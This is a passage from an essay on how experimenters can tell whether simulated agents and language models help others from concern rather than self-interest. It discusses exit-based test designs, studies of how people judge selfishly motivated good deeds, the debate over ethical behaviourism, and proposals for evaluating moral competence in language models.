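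A simulated version would need more than an exit. The agent must learn beforehand that leaving removes its partner's distress from view, because otherwise it has no reason to expect relief from the exit. It must also be able to learn that the partner stays hungry after it leaves. If it can't, leaving would show ignorance rather than selfishness. Leaving must be easier than helping, and it must not end the run or bring the agent closer to food, because either would add a new reason to leave or stay. The experimenter should test agents with weak concern for the partner and agents with strong concern, each with an easy exit and a hard one.

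Batson had to infer how much empathy his students felt, but in a simulation an experimenter can set an agent's coupling to its partner and record its internal distress before and after the agent leaves its partner. If a strongly coupled agent's distress disappears when it leaves and it still turns back with food, relief from that distress can't explain its return.

A tougher test makes the selfish reason count against helping instead of removing it. Fearnley discusses a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to help her career. If the newspapers ignore her visit, the career motive is absent. If they plan to call her a hypocrite because her policies made the food bank necessary, her career gives her a reason to stay at home. An experimenter could do the same to a simulated helper by having a well-fed partner compete with it for fruit. An agent that still fed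 its partner would be acting against its selfish interest, which usually favored helping, as its concern for the partner did.

### How people judge good deeds with selfish motives

People may judge a selfish good deed more harshly than an act that does no good. Newman and Cain reported this in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), which Mao and colleagues cite for their example of the volunteer. In one of the four experiments, participants read about a man who went to work at a woman's workplace to win her affection. They judged him less moral if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, even though his motive was the same and the shelter gained a volunteer.

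Newman and Cain argue that the charitable setting makes people think the man could have helped without wanting anything in return. Nobody expects selfless work from someone in a coffee shop, so people don't make that comparison there. When the researchers pointed out that someone in his position could have chosen to do no good at all, people judged him less harshly.

This finding is about how people judge, and it doesn't show that the volunteer is worse than the man in the coffee shop. It does suggest being careful about using human ratings to compare artificial helpers. If raters learn that an agent earns points for feeding its partner, they might rate it below an agent that ignores its partner. A developer who selected agents by such ratings would then discard the more useful one. Asking separately how much good the agent did and how much credit it deserves, as Arpaly distinguishes them,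 would reduce this risk.

Mao and colleagues cite a study of small-scale societies by Barrett and colleagues (2016), which found substantial differences in how much intentions affected moral judgement. Ratings from one group are therefore an uncertain standard for an agent that will work with other people.

### Judging by behaviour alone

Mao and colleagues defend a purely behavioural test partly on the grounds that people can judge one another only by behaviour. The philosopher John Danaher made a bolder version of this argument, which he calls ethical behaviourism, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, meaning one whose interests count morally, people should treat the robot as having the same status. Without denying that inner states matter, he argues that behaviour is the only evidence of them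 anyone has, so it would be inconsistent to accept that evidence from animals or people and reject it from robots.

In his reply, *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), Jilles Smids argues that the best version of Danaher's view is an inference to the best explanation, in which people attribute pain to a screaming animal because pain explains the screaming better than anything else. If so, they should consider all the evidence relevant to the explanation, which for a robot includes how it was made, what its designers intended and what it is made of. If engineers built a machine to scream when touched, their intention explains the scream without any pain.

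Danaher and Smids are arguing about whom people should protect, not whose motives deserve praise, and a being could have interests without having morals. Smids's reply still applies more directly to simulated helpers than to most robots, because the designers of simulated helpers know exactly which reward they used. Mao's agent A, for example, carries fruit across a desert, but it was trained with a heavy penalty for being better fed than its partner. Anyone who knows about that penalty has a simpler explanation for the behavior than concern.

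The training reward doesn't settle an agent's motive either, because the same reward can produce different internal mechanisms. The strongest case for a motive would combine the reward, behaviour in situations outside the training, and measurements of what the network represents when it acts. Mao and colleagues chose behaviour because the inner workings of most modern agents are hard to interpret. That is a practical reason to start with behaviour, but the other evidence still matters.

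### Comparing agents with people

Haas, one of Mao's co-authors, had earlier proposed using small simulated worlds to study moral thinking in *Moral Gridworlds* (2020). *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes such a world, in which an agent learns to balance monetary profit against fairness, as people do in economic experiments. Its title refers to Allen's (2000) proposal to judge a machine's morality by whether people can tell its behaviour or conversation from a human's. The hope is that if human moral thinking also relies on learning from reward, the same principles can explain it and guide the design of machines.

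The shopkeeper problem arises again for fair dealing in such a world. If fair offers earn more because other players reject unfair ones, an agent can learn to be fair purely for profit. To test whether profit is the agent's only motive, the experimenter would have to include some partners who can't reject an offer, and let the agent know which ones they are.

AI researchers usually measure progress against human performance, but helping is also hard to compare between agents and people. A row of desert and a child's jellybean have no common scale, and an artificial agent may have nothing that corresponds to an intention. One partial solution is to compare what each subject will do for another with what it will do for itself. Suppose a child will climb over four obstacles to get a toy for herself and three to fetch one for somebody else, a ratio of 0.75. If an agent will cross 16 rows of desert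 for its own fruit and 8 for its partner's, its ratio is 0.5. The units cancel, so the ratios can be compared, but they don't show that the child and the agent helped for similar reasons.

### Moral performance and moral competence

The gap between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reason is even wider with language models, because a model can produce a good moral answer without giving anything up. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is close to Markovits's condition for moral worth, applied to outputs instead of actions, although a competent model wouldn't necessarily deserve praise.

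Joshua May, a co-author who also wrote the encyclopedia article on psychological egoism, explained the problems with existing tests to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Models have probably seen the standard moral dilemmas in training, along with what people have written about them, so a good answer may come from memory. Models can also change their answers for no good reason. In one case, they gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. Moral norms also differ between cultures, and a clever test can't remove that difficulty.

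Haas and colleagues recommend new and deliberately difficult cases, with many versions of each, only some of which should change the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. This method follows the same logic as varying the partner's benefit and colour in the fruit experiment. It is more informative than only increasing what the agent gives up to help, because it tests which considerations the model responds to as well as how strongly it holds to an answer. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

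Most existing studies can't settle the matter. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for moral verdicts. Only two used interactive scenarios, and by the survey's assessment only one left the model to pick out the morally relevant details from raw information. Snoswell and colleagues add that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them.

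The simulated helping task is simple, but a similar task could be used to test language models. Without being asked what it ought to do, the tall agent has to notice that another agent needs something and give up time from its own task to provide it. Arpaly lists noticing such things as one of three signs of moral concern, along with emotion and persistence, because people tend to notice what they care about. An experimenter could give a language model a long task in which a colleague's message, placed among many routine ones, reveals an urgent problem that the model could fix using part of a limited budget. The experimenter could then vary how serious the problem is, how much of the budget the fix would use, and irrelevant details such as the colleague's name, and record whether the model notices the problem and whether it acts.
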